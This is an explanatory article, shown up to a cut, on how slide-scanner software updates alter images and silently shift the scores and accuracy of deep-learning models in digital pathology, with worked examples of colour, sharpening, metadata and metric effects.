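# How scanner software updates can degrade deep-learning models in digital pathology

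## Slide scanners, the networks that read their images, and dataset shift

Digital pathology is the diagnosis of disease from digital images of tissue instead of from glass slides under a microscope. A slide scanner photographs the entire glass slide at high magnification. The resulting whole-slide image goes to a pathologist's screen and, in some laboratories, to a deep-learning model, a neural network that has learned from many labelled examples to find or grade disease. The manufacturer updates the scanner's software from time to time, and an update can alter the colour or sharpness of every later image. A network trained on the earlier images may then make more mistakes, even though neither the network nor the glass slides have changed. In *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners*, Ji, Salmon and colleagues (2025) list software updates and worn or damaged scanner parts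 among the unexpected changes that can lead to wrong diagnoses even after developers have tuned a network to one laboratory.

Some hospitals already scan slides routinely, but their use of the networks is fairly new. Geneva University Hospitals began diagnosing from screens in 2019 and now scan more than 230,000 slides a year. Matzko, Kucukgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*, searched for authorised products up to February 2026 and found only four authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration and at least nine with the European CE mark. Hospitals also build networks for their own use, including one from Geneva that illustrates the whole path from tissue to report.

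### From a biopsy to a report

The Geneva network, HPyloriDet, looks for *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that infects the stomach lining. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* (Janowczyk, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hospital built the network and put it into use.

The slide starts as a small piece of stomach tissue. *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual laboratory steps. Technicians soak the tissue in a formaldehyde solution to stop decay, embed it in paraffin wax and cut slices 2 to 5 thousandths of a millimetre thick. The slices are almost transparent, so the laboratory stains them. The most common stain, haematoxylin and eosin, turns cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. For *H. pylori*, the Geneva laboratory uses an antibody stain that leaves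 a brown deposit on the bacteria.

The scanner then photographs the slide, and its software turns the raw sensor signal into an image. A whole-slide image of a large sample can measure more than 100,000 pixels on each side and take up more than 10 gigabytes. The file usually holds several copies of the image at different resolutions, which lets a pathologist zoom in and out as on an online map.

An image of that size is too large for most networks to process at once, so software cuts it into small squares called patches. HPyloriDet first finds the tissue on a low-magnification copy. It keeps the regions where the brown stain exceeds a minimum intensity and cuts patches from them. A neural network gives each patch a score, which is higher when the patch is more likely to contain bacteria, and a statistical step combines the patch results into one classification for the slide. If a scanner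 software update rendered the same stain slightly paler, some regions would fall below the minimum intensity and the network would never process them.

The analysis takes just under two minutes on average. The pathologist then opens the slide and finds coloured marks over the suspicious regions, with the twenty highest-scoring patches on a separate sheet. The pathologist makes the diagnosis and signs the report.

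Other systems differ in the middle steps of this process. Ji and colleagues built two networks that grade prostate cancer. The first sorts each patch into benign tissue or one of three cancer patterns, and another model turns these results into a grade for the whole biopsy. The second uses a pathology foundation model, a large network pretrained on many unlabelled slide images, to convert each patch into a list of numerical features, from which a small model computes the grade. They trained both on about 2.9 million patches, all from a single model of scanner.

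### Dataset shift

A network's test results carry over to new slides only if the new slides resemble the old ones. Dataset shift is the failure of that condition: the data a network meets in use differ from the data its developers had. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, put it in notation. Let $X$ be an image and $Y$ its label, for instance "cancer" or "no cancer". The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ gives the probability of each combination of image and label. Dataset shift means that

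$$P_{\mathrm{tr}}(X,Y) \neq P_{\mathrm{te}}(X,Y),$$

where "tr" stands for the training data and "te" for the data in use.

The inequality alone gives no hint of what went wrong. Castro and colleagues therefore add a third variable, $Z$, for the patient's actual anatomy, which nobody observes directly. When disease shapes the tissue and the tissue determines the image, the joint distribution splits into three factors:

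$$P(X,Y,Z) = P(Y)\,P(Z\mid Y)\,P(X\mid Z).$$

$P(Y)$ is the proportion of slides that show the disease. A change in this proportion is called prevalence shift, and it can happen when a hospital joins a screening programme and starts receiving many more healthy samples. $P(Z\mid Y)$ describes how the disease appears in the tissue, and it would change if a new variant of a tumour became common. $P(X\mid Z)$ describes how tissue becomes an image. A change in it is called acquisition shift, and *RadEdit* (2023) lists differences in scanner software, manufacturer and hardware among the causes. A software update does not change the patients or their tissue, so it affects only $P(X\mid Z)$.

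Labels can shift too. When people assign labels by looking at images, two laboratories with different grading habits may label the same image differently. The network's measured accuracy then falls even though the images have not changed.

Staining needs more care, because it also lies between the tissue and the image. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, treat a new staining protocol as acquisition shift in a broad sense. For scanner updates it helps to add the glass slide, $G$, as an intermediate step:

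$$P(X\mid Z) = \sum_{G} P(X\mid G)\,P(G\mid Z).$$

Staining changes $P(G\mid Z)$, the slide that a given tissue yields, while the scanner changes $P(X\mid G)$, the image that a given slide yields. Scanning the same glass slide twice therefore isolates the scanner's effect, which comparing two hospitals cannot do.

The relative size of these effects varies by task. In an experiment on detecting dividing cells in breast tumours, *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* attributes most of a strong shift to the scanner. Slide preparation and the difference between dog and human tissue together had a much smaller effect, and inconsistent labels reduced accuracy somewhat further.

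The cause of a shift matters because different causes need different remedies. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), methods that correct acquisition shift fail under prevalence shift. For example, if a clinic starts to see more cancer, the model's scores should rise, and a correction that pushed them back to their old distribution would hide some of the new cases.

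### Measures of accuracy

A scanner software update can change one measure of a network's performance without changing another. The examples below use a hypothetical laboratory with 1,000 slides, 100 of them diseased. Its network classifies 90 of the diseased slides and 45 of the 900 disease-free slides as positive.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operating threshold | The fixed score above which a slide counts as positive | At a threshold of 0.5, a slide scoring 0.62 is positive |
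| Sensitivity | Share of diseased slides called positive | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| Specificity | Share of disease-free slides called negative | 855 of 900, or 95% |
| AUC | Probability that a random diseased slide scores higher than a random disease-free one | At an AUC of 0.97, the diseased slide scores higher in 97 of 100 such pairs |
| Score calibration | Match between scores and the true frequency of disease | Of slides scoring about 0.8, about 80% should be diseased |
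| F1 | Harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of positive calls that are right | Precision is 90 of 135, or 67%, so F1 is 0.77 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance: $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, with $p_o$ the observed and $p_e$ the chance agreement | Agreement is 94.5% against 79.2% by chance, so kappa is 0.74 |

Researchers often use a weighted kappa for grades. In the linear version that Ji and colleagues chose, confusing grade 1 with grade 4 counts three times as much as confusing grade 1 with grade 2.

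Developers set the threshold to suit the tool's purpose. The Geneva team wanted a screening tool with nearly 100% sensitivity and accepted some false alarms to achieve this. Roschewitz and colleagues chose the point at which sensitivity equals specificity. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* used the Youden index to find the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity.

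Now suppose that only 20 of the invented laboratory's 1,000 slides are diseased, and that the network still has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. F1 drops from 0.77 to 0.41 and kappa from 0.74 to 0.40, even though neither the scanner nor the network has changed. A laboratory that tracked only F1 or kappa could mistake a change in its patients for a fault in its images.

AUC has the opposite weakness. If an update lowered every score by 0.1, the order of the slides and the AUC would stay the same, but every diseased slide that used to score between 0.5 and 0.6 would fall below the 0.5 threshold, and sensitivity would drop. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a set of recommendations agreed on by a large international consortium, warns that the field's usual measures often fail to reflect what matters in the clinic.

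### Why the failure is silent

A trained network performs a fixed calculation, so it produces a score for any image of the right size, whether or not the image resembles those it was trained on. Unless the developers have added a separate check on the input, a score from an unfamiliar image has the same format as any other. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) uses the term "silent performance degradation" for cases where a model keeps producing predictions after they have stopped corresponding properly to the patient's condition.

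The network's own records are of little help either, because an engineer who checks them will find the same version that the hospital approved. Janowczyk and colleagues point out that a properly installed network with fixed software versions should not drift on its own. When its performance changes, the cause usually lies upstream, in staining, scanning or data handling.

Pathologists work around a good deal of variation, so an image altered by a scanner update may not raise their suspicion. Dammak and colleagues note that folds, air bubbles and uneven stain rarely prevent a diagnosis, since a pathologist can usually have the slide repaired or a new section cut. An algorithm has to work with the image it gets, and it can fail on a flaw that is only a minor nuisance to a person. A slight change in colour or sharpness is harder to notice than an air bubble, so a pathologist has even less reason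 to stop.

The correct diagnosis would expose the error, but the system does not have it when it scores the image. Castro and colleagues note more generally that images in clinical use arrive without verified labels, which makes performance difficult or impossible to assess. How long it takes to learn the correct answer depends on the task. In Kopanitsa's study of four clinical prediction systems, none of them in pathology, true outcomes became known after one day to eight weeks.

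Pathology has an advantage here because a pathologist usually examines the same slide and can overrule the network. This protects individual patients better than it reveals a rise in the network's error rate. In Geneva's validation, HPyloriDet already missed 7% of positive patches, so one more miss looks like ordinary error. Detecting a rise would require comparing the network's results with an independent reading over many slides. The pathologist's reading may not be independent if the tool's marks are on screen. Geneva's pathologists took 26% less time per case with the marks visible, which may mean that they searched the unmarked areas less closely.

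Even a laboratory that collects outcomes can monitor the wrong metric. One of Kopanitsa's systems predicts the deterioration of hospital patients from their records. In its first six months of use, its AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, while its calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too moderate, fell from 1.01 to 0.88. The system still ranked patients about as well as before, but its predicted risks had become less reliable.

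Performance does not inevitably decline. HPyloriDet gave comparable results when the Geneva team scanned the same slide on different scanners. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found degradation over time in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations, but warns against treating that figure as a forecast for pathology tools.

### Real updates, simulated updates and scanner comparisons

The most direct evidence comes from comparing results on the same material under the old and new software after a real update. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) did this for breast ultrasound in *The impact of updated imaging software*. They took stiffness measurements from 385 patients with both versions of a manufacturer's software and used them to test models trained on measurements from the old version. AUC rose for two models and fell for a third, from 0.894 to 0.847. The result applies only loosely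 to pathology because the models used a few measured values rather than images.

In a simulated update, researchers alter existing images to imitate the effects of new software. When Roschewitz and colleagues sharpened mammograms in this way, the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed suddenly and substantially. A simulation is easy to repeat and holds everything else constant. However, the researchers choose what to change and by how much, and a manufacturer's actual update may change something else or several things at once.

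Most of the evidence in pathology compares different scanners. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports a careful comparison of 112 tumour cases, all stained at one hospital and scanned on three machines. Some foundation models lost accuracy when the training and test images came from different scanners, while others stayed about as accurate. Comparisons between hospitals are harder to interpret. In the study by Ji and colleagues, each of the four sites had its own scanner, staining and patients, and not all of the sites shared a grading pathologist.

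A different scanner has a different lens, sensor, light source and software, so switching scanners probably reduces a network's performance more than a typical software update does, even when the slides are identical. Accordingly, Janowczyk and colleagues would fully revalidate a network for a new scanner model but accept a more limited check for an upgrade within the same model. This is a sensible working rule, though not a guarantee. A scanner comparison shows that a network is sensitive to how the image is made, but it cannot measure the loss from a particular update, which depends on the processing steps that the update changes.

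## What a scanner's software does to an image, and what an update can change

A scanner's software makes a long series of adjustments as it produces an image file, and an update can alter any of them. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) guidance to manufacturers, *Technical Performance Assessment of Digital Pathology Whole Slide Imaging Devices* (2016), separates image acquisition, which turns the glass slide into a digital file, from image display, which shows the file on a screen. A pathologist depends on both, but a deep-learning model usually reads the file directly.

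### From the lamp to the sensor

A scanner shines a lamp through the stained tissue. The lamp's brightness and colour change over time, and the FDA asks manufacturers how much both vary during one slide, one working day and the life of the device. Software sets the exposure, which is how long the sensor collects light. A longer exposure brightens the whole image, and if it is too long, faintly stained tissue looks as white as bare glass.

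The light is also uneven across the field of view, and some elements of the sensor respond more strongly than others. Flat-field correction removes these differences. For each element the software computes

$$c = \frac{r-d}{w-d},$$

where $r$ is the reading from the slide, $d$ the reading in darkness and $w$ the reading through clear glass. Suppose an element reads 450 through tissue, 900 through clear glass and 0 in darkness. Its corrected value is 0.50. If the software still held an old clear-glass reading of 1,000, the value would be 0.45, and the same spot would look too dark in every field. 3DHISTECH's *What is new*, a scanner manufacturer's release notes, describes a correction of this kind for fluorescence scans, which record glowing dyes instead of ordinary stains. It keeps the brightness step between neighbouring fields below 3%.

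The sensor turns light into numbers. Many colour cameras have a single chip under a mosaic of red, green and blue filters. Each element of the chip measures one colour, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring elements, so a new estimation method can change fine coloured edges. Software also sets the gain, which multiplies both the signal and its noise. The *Microlucida software Release Notes* (2020), for a slide-scanning program from MBF Bioscience, list a fix for cameras whose saved images were brighter than the live view.

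Focusing software takes measurements at several heights and uses them to position the lens. Because measuring everywhere is slow, version 1.15 of 3DHISTECH's software measured only selected points and estimated the heights between them, which made scanning 30% faster. If the tissue bulges between two measured points, the estimate can be wrong and the nuclei there will blur, which softens their outlines and erases the fine texture inside them. Dammak and colleagues point out that neither higher magnification nor smaller pixels will recover detail lost to poor focus.

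### Colour and tone in a single pixel

The sensor's red, green and blue readings do not match what a person would see. White balance multiplies each channel by a constant so that clear glass looks neutral. A colour matrix then mixes the channels to compensate for the difference between the camera's filters and the human eye. Last, a tone curve converts the amount of light into stored values, usually from 0 to 255, and assigns more of them to the dark tones.

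Consider a hypothetical pixel in a purple nucleus. After white balance and the colour matrix, its red, green and blue values are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.35, where 1 is clear glass. The old software applies the tone curve

$$\text{stored value} = 255 \times v^{1/2.2},$$

which gives (148, 108, 158). An update changes the exponent from 1/2.2 to 1/2.0, and the same pixel becomes (140, 99, 151). Every channel is 7 to 9 levels darker. Clear glass stays at 255, so the nucleus now stands out more from the background.

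Suppose instead that the update keeps the old tone curve but changes the matrix, replacing the red value $R$ with $1.5R - 0.4G - 0.1B$. The pixel's red value rises from 0.30 to 0.355 and its stored red from 148 to 159, while green and blue stay the same, so the nucleus becomes pinker. Because the three coefficients add up to 1, clear glass and neutral greys do not change, and a technician who checked the scanner with an empty slide would find nothing wrong.

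Delta E expresses such a difference in one number. Inoue and Yagi (2020), in *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging*, give the calculation. A matrix converts the light values into a device-independent description of colour, and a further formula turns that into lightness ($L^*$), a red-green value ($a^*$) and a yellow-blue value ($b^*$). Delta E is the distance between two colours on these axes:

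$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\Delta L^*)^2 + (\Delta a^*)^2 + (\Delta b^*)^2}.$$

On a screen that still uses the old tone curve, the color of the pixel in the first example changes from (51.4, 25.7, −21.6) to (48.0, 26.8, −22.5). The Delta E between the two colors is about 3.7, nearly all of it from the loss of lightness. CIEDE2000, a newer formula that matches human perception more closely, gives about 3.5.

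According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for a recent Leica scanner application, Leica compared a new version of its image viewer with the old one and counted two images as identical if at least 95% of their pixels differed by less than 3 on the CIEDE2000 scale. An image would fail if more than one pixel in twenty changed as much as the nucleus above. Leica also compared images in its own file format, SVS, with images in DICOM, the general standard for medical images. They differed by about 1.3 on average and passed. This test is reasonable for a viewer, since a person would struggle to see the difference, but a network receives different pixel values from the two files.

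### Edges, seams and compression

Sharpening exaggerates the difference between a pixel and its surroundings. A common method subtracts a blurred copy from the image and adds part of the result back:

$$\text{output} = \text{image} + k\,(\text{image} - \text{blurred copy}).$$

For example, a nucleus might have a value of 100 and the paler tissue next to it a value of 180. At the border, the blurred copy might have values of 120 on the nucleus side and 160 on the other. With $k = 0.5$, the two border pixels become 90 and 190, so the difference between them grows from 80 levels to 100. The same formula also amplifies random noise. 3DHISTECH warns that its sharpening option for fluorescence scans may add noise and slightly alter measurements, and tells users to switch it off before measuring anything. Noise reduction instead averages neighbouring pixels, which removes grain but can also remove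 the fine texture of a nucleus.

The scanner photographs the slide in many small pieces, and stitching software aligns them into one picture. An alignment error of a few pixels can cut a nucleus in two or show part of it twice. Blending hides differences in brightness along the seams, but it also mixes pixels from two exposures.

Compression then shrinks the file. JPEG, a common method, divides the picture into small blocks and stores the fine detail in each block less precisely. A lower quality setting gives a smaller file with less texture and sometimes faint block edges. A network that relies on texture may then produce different results even if the colours look the same.

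### Scale and the information in the file

A slide file also contains metadata, such as the scanner's name and the width of tissue that each pixel covers. According to OpenSlide, a free software library for reading slides, there is no universal file format, and manufacturers usually don't document their own. Programs that read the files therefore have to interpret some of this information themselves.

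The most important number is microns per pixel, where a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre. Magnification is a poor substitute because two scanners can both operate at 40× when one has 0.5 microns per pixel and the other has 0.25, an example given by Dammak and colleagues. The recorded microns per pixel may also be missing or inaccurate, according to *openslide formats*, Debian's manual page for the OpenSlide library.

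The table shows the width software calculates for an 8-micron-wide nucleus after multiplying its width in pixels by a wrong value.

| True microns per pixel | Value in the file | Width in pixels | Calculated width | Calculated area compared with true area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 32 | 16 microns | 4 times |
| 0.208 | 0.235 | 38.5 | 9.0 microns | 1.28 times |
| 0.389 | 0.275 | 20.6 | 5.7 microns | Half |

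The errors in the table are hypothetical, but the last two rows use values from real equipment. The pixel sizes in the second row come from two scanners in a breast cancer study by Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Automatic grading of HER2 immunohistochemical whole-slide images*. The last row uses 3DHISTECH's formula, which divides the camera's pixel size by the total magnification and, for single-chip colour cameras, multiplies the result by √2. For a single-chip colour camera with 5.5-micron pixels at 20×, this gives 0.389 microns per pixel. Software set to the wrong camera type would omit the √2 and record 0.275.

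A wrong pixel size in the file affects a network as well as a measurement. Suppose a network was trained on images at 0.5 microns per pixel, and the program that prepares its input resizes every slide to that scale. For a slide scanned at 0.25 microns per pixel, the program should halve the image's width and height. If the file wrongly lists 0.5, the program doesn't resize it, so nuclei appear twice as wide as in the training images and each patch covers only a quarter of the usual tissue area.

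A correction to the metadata can also cause problems. According to its changelog, OpenSlide 4.0 began reporting microns per pixel for generic TIFF files whenever the value is available. A program that had used a default scale for these files might now switch to the recorded one, which would change the network's input even if the new scale is more accurate.

### ICC profiles and file readers

An ICC profile is a standard file that describes how a device's colour values correspond to measured colours. The simplest kind contains the measured colours of the device's red, green and blue, a tone curve for each, and a white point (HexDocs, *Color.ICC.Profile*). A program applies the profile by reversing the tone curves and then using a matrix to calculate the measured colour. It can then convert the result to sRGB, the usual colour standard for screens.

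Some scanners convert the image to sRGB before saving it. Others save the camera's own colours and embed a profile so that a later program can do the conversion. Some do neither, and the reader of the file has to guess the right conversion. In *Effects of Color Calibration via ICC Profile on Inter-scanner Generalization*, Ingale, Joshi and colleagues at the diagnostics company Tempus name the missing conversion as one obstacle to using a network on several scanners.

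When a file contains an embedded colour profile, the colours a network receives depend on the program that opens the file. OpenSlide 4.0 added functions that read profiles from several manufacturers' files, according to OpenSlide's *Releases*. Its Python version attaches the profile to each piece of the image it returns, and the user's program may or may not apply it. Two laboratories could therefore open the same file and feed different pixel values to the same network.

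Updates to file readers have already changed such defaults. Kitware's *ICC Color Profile Correction* announced that version 1.20.0 of large_image, a library for displaying and analysing slides, would apply profiles by default. OpenSlide's *News* reports two smaller changes from 2023. The example viewing tools began converting images to sRGB by default in July and changed the conversion rule in October. These changes affected only example tools and documentation, but a laboratory that had built its own software on the examples could have adopted them. Unlike a scanner update, a reader update can also alter the colours of slides already in the archive.

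Many analysis programs ignore profiles. In *Keeping Your Eye On Image Color*, Olson, an engineer at Leica Biosystems, writes that most image analysis works on raw colour values without colour correction. Such a program is affected by a new tone curve but not by a new embedded profile. If a program does apply profiles, a scanner update that changed the tone curve and supplied a matching profile might make little difference.

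### What real updates have changed

The clearest example comes from Leica's GT 450, which has a research version and a diagnostic version called the GT 450 DX. The *Aperio GT 450 1.1.0.5000 Patch Notice* (2022) lists an improved focusing algorithm, a more sensitive check for out-of-focus images, and several new ICC profiles to compensate for differences between the cameras in individual scanners. This single update thus affected both sharpness and colour information. Olson writes that the parts that determine raw colour typically stay the same within one scanner model, but even if the parts are the same type, individual cameras evidently differ enough to need different profiles.

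3DHISTECH has changed its images more visibly. Version 1.15 added sharpening for ordinary stained slides, and version 1.17 added a new focusing method. Version 1.16 made 40× images brighter, but only in combination with new filters in the lamp assembly. The software could also run on a scanner with the old filters, but 3DHISTECH warned that 40× scans would then be very poor. A pathologist would probably notice this drop in quality, but not a small change in focusing or sharpening.

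Other updates affect the structure of the file. Release 1.3.3 for the Aperio GT 450 lets laboratories choose how many reduced-size copies of the image each file contains (*Aperio GT 450 Release 1.3.3 Customer Notice*, 2024). Leica offered the option to improve viewing in other companies' software. After a laboratory changed this setting, a program that finds tissue on a low-magnification copy, as Geneva's HPyloriDet does, could receive a copy at a different magnification if it always opened the third one, for example.

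A scanner update that a laboratory installs for its security fixes can also change the images. The *Aperio GT 450 DX Release 1.2.4 Patch Notice* (2025) lists security patches, a new operating system and a new starting point for the pixel grid in thumbnails and full-size images. The new starting point does not change colour or texture, but software that uses it to place marks on the tissue could put them in the wrong position.

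Some updates have an unknown effect on the image. Leica's *Aperio GT 450 DX 1.1.1 and 1.1.2 Patch Notice* (2023) lists new drivers for the frame grabber, which transfers data from the camera to the computer. The FDA summary includes the frame grabber in the pixel pipeline, the chain of components that can affect image quality. A new driver may leave every pixel unchanged, but confirming this would require comparing images from before and after the update.

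Updates can also add scanning modes. The FDA summary covers five functions that Leica added to the GT 450 DX through software alone. One is scanning at 20×, which CAP Today (2023) describes as a way to save storage space when 40× is unnecessary. Another automatically rescans a slide when a tilt has spoiled the image. Leica did not repeat its earlier precision and clinical studies because the hardware and optics had not changed. Those studies supported the scanner's use by pathologists, so they do not show that a network trained on 40× images would work at 20×.

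Some releases add several corrections at once. MBF Bioscience's *Microlucida Release Notes* (2026) list flat-field correction, background subtraction and blending as additions to its slide-scanning software. If a network's scores changed after such a release, a laboratory would have to switch off the new functions one by one to find the cause.

Software also controls white balance, the tone curve, noise reduction and the compression quality of ordinary stained slides. An update could change any of these, but none has a documented example as clear as those for focus and sharpening. Release notes also contain few numbers. Leica, for instance, describes its new focusing algorithm in a single sentence and does not quantify the gain in sharpness.

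### How changes reach the scanner

Some updates need a person at the machine. To install version 1.16, a technician had to save two of 3DHISTECH's settings files, remove the old program and install the new one. Others take little effort. According to Nikon's *Digital Sight Series* instructions, the user updates a microscope camera by starting an update program and clicking a button, and the installation takes about a minute. That update reduced horizontal streaks in very dark or high-contrast images.

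Manufacturers can also service scanners remotely. Leica Biosystems' administration software gives service access to several scanners from one computer. The *Aperio GT 450 1.0.1 Patch Notice* (2019) mentions a remote test that Leica's support staff use to calculate gains and a file of scanner settings that its engineers can import. Since 2022, Leica's staff have also been able to assign a specific ICC profile to a scanner. These notices document remote service but not the installation of new software versions over the network, although that is technically possible.

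Service access matters because settings can change without a new version number. If an engineer assigned a different ICC profile, the scanner's files would contain new colour information, but its software version could stay the same. A laboratory that recorded only version numbers would miss the change unless the manufacturer had to announce it.

### Why a pathologist may see nothing wrong

Jiang and colleagues compared images that three scanners produced of breast cancer slides stained brown for the protein HER2. One scanner gave warm colours and very dark brown areas, some so dark that they lost detail. Another gave cooler colours and a weaker brown, and the third showed more noise in the background. The researchers judged that these differences generally do not interfere with a pathologist's reading but can cause errors in algorithms that depend on pixel intensity. They did not test how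 pathologists performed with each scanner's images.

Experiments on screens offer more direct evidence. Inoue and Yagi measured 23 displays with identical settings and found that the colours differed, even between displays of the same model. They write that most pathologists fail to notice such differences. Their review also describes an experiment in which calibrated screens shortened the average time to diagnosis from 6.3 to 4.9 seconds without improving accuracy. Another study also found no effect on accuracy, although a manufacturer's experiments did find an improvement. These results suggest that pathologists tolerate moderate colour differences well, but a screen, unlike a scanner, cannot remove detail from the file.

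Pathologists still rely partly on colour. In another study that Inoue and Yagi cite, colour-blind pathologists identified 94% of features correctly, compared with 99% for colleagues with normal vision. The difference is small for such a large loss of colour information, probably because much of the diagnosis depends on the shape of the cells and the arrangement of the tissue. A slightly darker tone curve changes neither. Pathologists also have no reason to open the same slide from before and after an update, and a small overall shift is hard to detect without the old image alongside.

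When a laboratory gets a new scanner model, Olson suggests that users adjust their viewer or let their eyes adapt, but analysis algorithms need retuning on images from that model.

The pathologist and the network may also receive different versions of the same image. In Philips's pathology system, the viewing software sharpens the image and enhances its contrast after the scan, according to the company's 2021 regulatory summary, which Innolitics republishes. A network that reads the stored file directly would bypass both steps. If an update made the stored images slightly softer, the network could therefore receive the full loss of sharpness, while the viewer's sharpening partly hid it from the pathologist.

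## How a changed image shifts a network's scores, and when recalibration can undo it

A scanner update changes the pixel values the network receives, and because the network's calculations are fixed, its scores change too. Sometimes every score shifts by about the same amount, and a laboratory can correct the shift without any new diagnoses. In other cases, the scores separate diseased from disease-free slides less well, and adjusting them cannot restore the lost separation.

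### From pixels to a score

Convolutional networks, long the standard type for images, begin with small filters. Each filter multiplies the values in a square of pixels by fixed weights, adds the results and moves on to the next square. One filter might subtract a pixel's value from its neighbour's, which gives a large number at the edge of a nucleus. The network then adds a constant to each sum and replaces any negative result with zero.

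These last two operations can magnify a small change in the image. In the earlier sharpening example, the pixels on either side of a nucleus border had values of 100 and 180. An edge filter gives 80, and adding a constant of −70 leaves an output of 10. Sharpening widened the gap to 100, which triples the output to 30. If an update instead softened the image and narrowed the gap to 65, the output would be zero, the same as if the nucleus had no edge there.

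Colour changes affect some filters much more than others. The purple nucleus pixel in the earlier example had red, green and blue values of (148, 108, 158), and a new tone curve darkened it to (140, 99, 151). The output of a filter that subtracts green from red barely changes, from 40 to 41, while a filter that adds up how far the three channels lie below white goes from 351 to 375. The new colour matrix, which raised only the red value, to 159, increases the first filter's output sharply, from 40 to 51, but lowers the second's only slightly, from 351 to 340.

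Later layers apply further filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so their results describe larger structures, such as the shape of a gland. Most recent pathology foundation models use another design, the vision transformer, which divides a patch into small squares and repeatedly combines information from all of them. Both designs produce a list of features, $h_1,\dots,h_n$. In the simplest case, the last step is a weighted sum:

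$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n + b.$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ stay fixed after training. If an update changes each feature by $\Delta h_i$, the score changes by

$$\Delta s = w_1\Delta h_1 + w_2\Delta h_2 + \dots + w_n\Delta h_n.$$

Many networks then convert $s$ to a number between 0 and 1, which leaves the order of the slides as it was.

Suppose a network has a feature for coarse texture in the nuclei, with a weight of 2, and an update softens the image and lowers this feature by 0.4 on every slide. Every score then falls by 0.8. This is a score shift, in which the scores change but stay in the same order. Now suppose the feature falls by 0.4 on cancer slides but stays the same on benign ones, whose smoother nuclei have little coarse texture to lose. The cancer scores then move towards the benign scores and overlap with them more, which is a loss of separation. A real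 update could easily cause some of both effects.

Some evidence suggests that changing scanners moves features fairly uniformly. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) used a public collection of closely matching tissue digitised by seven scanners. For each scanner, they plotted the features that the foundation model H-Optimus-0 produced for 225 colorectal cancer patches. The cloud of points kept a similar shape from scanner to scanner and mostly changed position, as a score shift would require.

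However, the plots reduced 1,536 features to two dimensions, so they could hide changes that differ from patch to patch. Filiot and colleagues also tested whether the model could match a patch from one scanner to the same patch from another. They found reliable matches only in the last few layers and concluded that correcting the final features can reduce the scanner's effect but not remove it.

The effect on accuracy also varies from network to network. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* tested models that predict a genetic feature of colorectal cancer under different stain intensities and colours. Strong staining tended to improve performance slightly and weak staining to reduce it modestly, but some models showed the reverse. An update that makes images paler could therefore make one network in a laboratory less accurate but have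 no effect on another, or improve it slightly.

### Why a network may rely on the scanner

During training, a network learns to use whatever helps predict the label, including image properties unrelated to disease. Suppose a cancer centre supplied most of the tumour slides in a training set, and its scanner produced sharper images than those at the other hospitals. Sharpness would then predict cancer in the training data, and the network would probably learn to use it. If an update later softened the images at the cancer centre, scores there would fall even if the nuclei remained clear.

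Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines it as relying on an accessible cue that does not represent the intended clinical relation and that fails when it is removed, reversed or carried over to a new setting.

Foundation models pick up such cues. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) evaluated ten public models and found that their features predicted the medical centre more accurately than they predicted the tissue source or cancer type. When classifiers built on these features misclassified an image, it was often because the image resembled images of another class from the same centre.

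Filiot and colleagues used the foundation model Phikon-v2 to extract features from lymph-node patches from five Dutch centres, then clustered the patches by those features alone. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the clusters matched the medical centre at 0.46 and the presence of tumour at 0.00. The three centres that used the same scanner model merged into one cluster, while the two centres with other scanners each formed their own. This suggests that the clusters reflect the scanner more than the staining, since three separate laboratories would be unlikely to stain their slides identically.

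A scanner's signature in the features does not prove that a classifier relies on it, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* points out. The classifier could give those features a weight of zero. Stronger evidence comes from PathoROB, a benchmark covering 20 models and 34 medical centres, which *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) introduced to measure how non-biological features affect foundation models. The study deliberately linked the centre to the label in the training data. This made technical cues more useful and led to errors in the classifiers built on the features.

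### When all scores move together

A hypothetical laboratory with 1,000 slides, 200 of them with cancer, illustrates the effect of a pure score shift. The network's raw scores, before any conversion to the range from 0 to 1, follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, $N(0,1)$, for disease-free slides and $N(2,1)$ for cancer slides. A slide is positive if its raw score is above 1.

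Sensitivity and specificity are both $\Phi(1)$, or 84%, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The AUC is $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2})$, or 0.92. After an update lowers every score by 0.8, cancer slides follow $N(1.2,1)$ and disease-free slides $N(-0.8,1)$. Sensitivity drops to $\Phi(0.2)$, or 58%, and specificity rises to $\Phi(1.8)$, or 96%.

| | Before the update | After the update |
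|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84% | 58% |
| Specificity | 84% | 96% |
| Cancers missed, of 200 | 32 | 84 |
| False alarms, of 800 | 127 | 29 |
| Share called positive | 29.5% | 14.5% |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The network misses 52 more cancers but makes 98 fewer false alarms, so its overall accuracy rises from 84% to 89%. A laboratory that tracked only accuracy would conclude that the update had helped.

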